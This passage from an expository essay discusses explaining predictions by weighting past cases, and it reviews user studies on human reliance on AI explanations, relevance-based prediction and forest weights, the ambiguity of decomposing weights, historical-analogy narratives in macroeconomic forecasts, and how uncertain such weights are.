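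*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller study with 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Participants answered 16 questions on their own, then answered them again with a random forest's predictions. Half of the predictions came with a feature attribution, and half came with the two nearest past cases, including each case's true outcome and what the forest had predicted for it. The researchers chose the questions so that the forest was wrong on 6 of the 16.

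| Task | No AI | Prediction and feature attribution | Prediction and similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The forest alone was right on 62.5% of these questions, so people shown similar cases did better than either the forest or people on their own. They were also misled less by its mistakes than people shown feature attributions. Across both tasks, participants saw 78 wrong predictions with each kind of explanation. With feature attributions, their correct answers to those questions fell from 31 without the forest to 16 with it, compared with a fall from 38 to 34 with similar cases.

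Chen and colleagues recorded participants thinking aloud. When the forest was wrong about the new case, participants answered correctly 20 times out of 23 if it was also wrong about both similar cases, but 9 times out of 33 if it was right about both. Seeing the forest's mistakes on comparable people seems to have helped participants most, and the weights contain no information about those mistakes. An analyst could easily add it, for instance by listing each past case's out-of-bag prediction next to its outcome.

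The study is too small to be strong evidence on its own, and the researchers call its statistics exploratory. It also had no group that saw the forest's prediction without an explanation, so the comparison with "no AI" cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the similar cases.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) did include people who received no explanation, and its results are less encouraging. It measured how often people gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right and, separately, how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. On the first measure, people shown examples did better than people shown feature attributions, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. On the second, they did worse than people given no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. Both ranges nearly reach zero, so the size of either effect is very uncertain.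 But together the results are consistent with examples making people more willing to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

The disagreement with Chen and colleagues may come from the tasks, the participants or the choice of examples. Researchers also measure different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this literature, lists studies that measure accuracy, agreement with the AI, changes of mind, or several versions of over-reliance. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaced participants with language models told to act as someone in a user study who sees the two nearest past cases. This method is cheap, but it can't establish what people would do.

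No published experiment appears to have shown people the exact weights behind a prediction. Chen and colleagues could have run one, since their models were forests, but they chose past cases by plain distance, which ignores what the forests had learned about which predictors matter. Nguyen and colleagues measured distance in the network's internal features, which is closer to how the network compares pictures, but they showed no weights either. So there is some evidence that similar cases can help people, but none on whether readers can make sensible use of a weight such as −0.12.

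### Which predictors made the cases alike

A list of past cases doesn't show why the model matched them with the new one, so readers tend to infer the reason themselves. Koster and Krüger do this with their table of five salaries. All five rows share the same gender, family status and sector, so they infer that these are highly relevant to the forest's predictions. The rows cover every survey year, so they infer that the year matters less. This is a reasonable guess, but three of the five rows are the same man, and those three would share a gender and sector whatever the forest had learned.

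The macroeconomic forecasts have the same gap. The neural network's forecast of a mild contraction in early 2025 gave a lot of weight to the financial crisis. In their paper, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues link the two periods through financial distress and volatile stock markets. Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel's policy brief, *Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies*, attributes the connection to "elevated uncertainty amidst strong momentum in stock markets". The weights are compatible with both explanations and don't show which is right.

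In a linear regression, one can divide a weight among the predictors, but not in a unique way if the predictors are correlated. Take the earlier example in which inflation and interest rates have a correlation of 0.9 and are now both one standard deviation above average. A past quarter had inflation two standard deviations above average and average interest rates, and its relevance was 1.05. That number is the product of the present values, the inverse of the correlation matrix and the past values, so the split depends on which two we multiply first:

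| Order of multiplication | Due to inflation | Due to interest rates | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values and matrix first | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Matrix and past values first | 10.53 | −9.47 | 1.05 |

Interest rates contribute nothing in the first split, but in the second they cancel nine tenths of the effect of inflation. Both splits are exact, so explaining a weight this way has the same problem as interpreting coefficients when predictors are correlated.

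Some researchers therefore show two explanations side by side. In his 2026 study of boosted trees with straight-line terms, Goulet Coulombe shows which predictors matter by shuffling each one and measuring how much worse the forecasts become. He then gives the weights of past quarters for particular forecasts. An analyst could similarly show a random forest's exact weights with Shapley values for the predictors. Both add up correctly, but they measure different things. A reader who sees that interest rates matter and that 1981 matters might wrongly conclude that 1981 matters because of interest rates.

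To connect the two, one could calculate Shapley values for the weight on 1981 instead of for the prediction. These would measure how each predictor changes that weight. Each past case would need a separate calculation, so this would work better for a short list of cases.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers allow a more direct link. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that even a few neighbours may be too complex to read when each has a great many predictors. One remedy is to find the smallest change to the new case that would alter its category. In the paper's example, the classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4. It labels a slightly altered version as a 9 because that version's nearest neighbour is a 9. Comparing the two versions shows which strokes made the first neighbour the closest.

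Adding a second explanation doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the 2024 experiment on explanation style, some people saw examples alone and others saw examples with feature attributions. Counted as one group, they held on to fewer of their own correct answers.

### Is relevance-based prediction more transparent?

Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington claim that relevance-based prediction is transparent in a way that neural networks are not. The claim has some merit because relevance follows from a fixed formula. An analyst can take any past case, work out how similar it is to the present and how unusual both are, and calculate its weight. With a network, the last-layer method produces weights from hundreds of hidden features that have no obvious meaning, so an analyst can check the arithmetic but not the reasons behind the weights.

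The advantage is largest for the simplest version of the method. With all the cases and one set of predictors, relevance-based prediction is ordinary least squares, so it can't be more transparent than a linear regression. The version that its inventors recommend for complicated data averages over many combinations of cases and predictors. Ten predictors have 1,023 possible subsets, and four thresholds for choosing cases would bring the number of combinations to 4,092. The final weights still reproduce the prediction, but no one could follow how a particular case got its weight. This version would fail Lipton's standard of simulatability, much as a network does.

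The same three researchers propose relevance-based importance to supply the missing explanation of the predictors. It compares the fit of combinations that include a predictor with the fit of those that leave it out. This suits the method, since fit also determines how much each combination counts. But it measures a predictor's value to the prediction as a whole, and doesn't explain why one past crisis was more relevant than another.

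Random forests, like relevance, give exact weights on past cases, and their weights are easier to read in one respect because none are negative. The stronger argument for relevance is that its rule for comparing cases is explicit. That matters to a reader who can follow the rule, but none of the experiments described above tested whether investors or anyone else can.

### Stories about history

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recommend the weights because they allow a "narrative reading" of forecasts. Policymakers already argue by historical analogy, so they can easily discuss a forecast in that form. They may also believe it too easily, because something notable happened in almost every year since 1961, and after seeing a large weight on a quarter, an economist can usually say why that quarter resembles the present. Even the false recession warnings of 2022 came with a sensible historical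 comparison.

There is some experimental evidence on persuasive explanations, but not on historical ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people each made 20 decisions with an AI's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read explanations that ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations did not significantly affect the accuracy of their decisions. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation, but extremely persuasive ones had less effect. If historical analogies work similarly, a calm and plausible story would raise people's confidence in a forecast without helping them judge it better.

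One could test this by giving economists the real weights for some forecasts and weights taken from unrelated dates for others. If they explained both sets equally fluently, they would be supplying the explanations themselves rather than drawing them from the weights.

### How certain are the weights?

A story about 1979 is also less convincing if a slightly different sample would have pointed to 1975. The confidence bands that the three economists leave to future work would help, but it isn't obvious what such a band should measure. In least squares the weights don't depend on the outcomes, so with the same predictors they would come out the same every time. They can still depend heavily on which cases happen to be in the sample. If the five-case example had lacked the case at x = 10, the weights for a prediction at x = 8 would have been:

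| x | All five cases | Without x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −1.40 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.68 | – |

The weight on the case at x = 4 goes from modest to by far the largest. Macroeconomic samples contain only a few severe crises, so if one of them had not occurred, the weights on the others might be quite different.

Training a neural network adds randomness to the weights. The economists already average the weights from 30 training runs, so they could also report how much each weight varies between runs. This would show whether a large weight on 1979 appears in most runs or only a few. The weight could also change if the data changed, so a band that covered only the variation between runs would be too narrow.

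The usual way to estimate the second kind is to draw bootstrap samples, refit the model to each, and see how the results vary. But more than a third of the samples would leave out the second quarter of 1979, so it would have no weight in them simply because it wasn't drawn. In other samples it would appear two or three times and its weight would be split among the copies. A useful band would need a method that keeps the quarter in every sample and varies the rest of the history.
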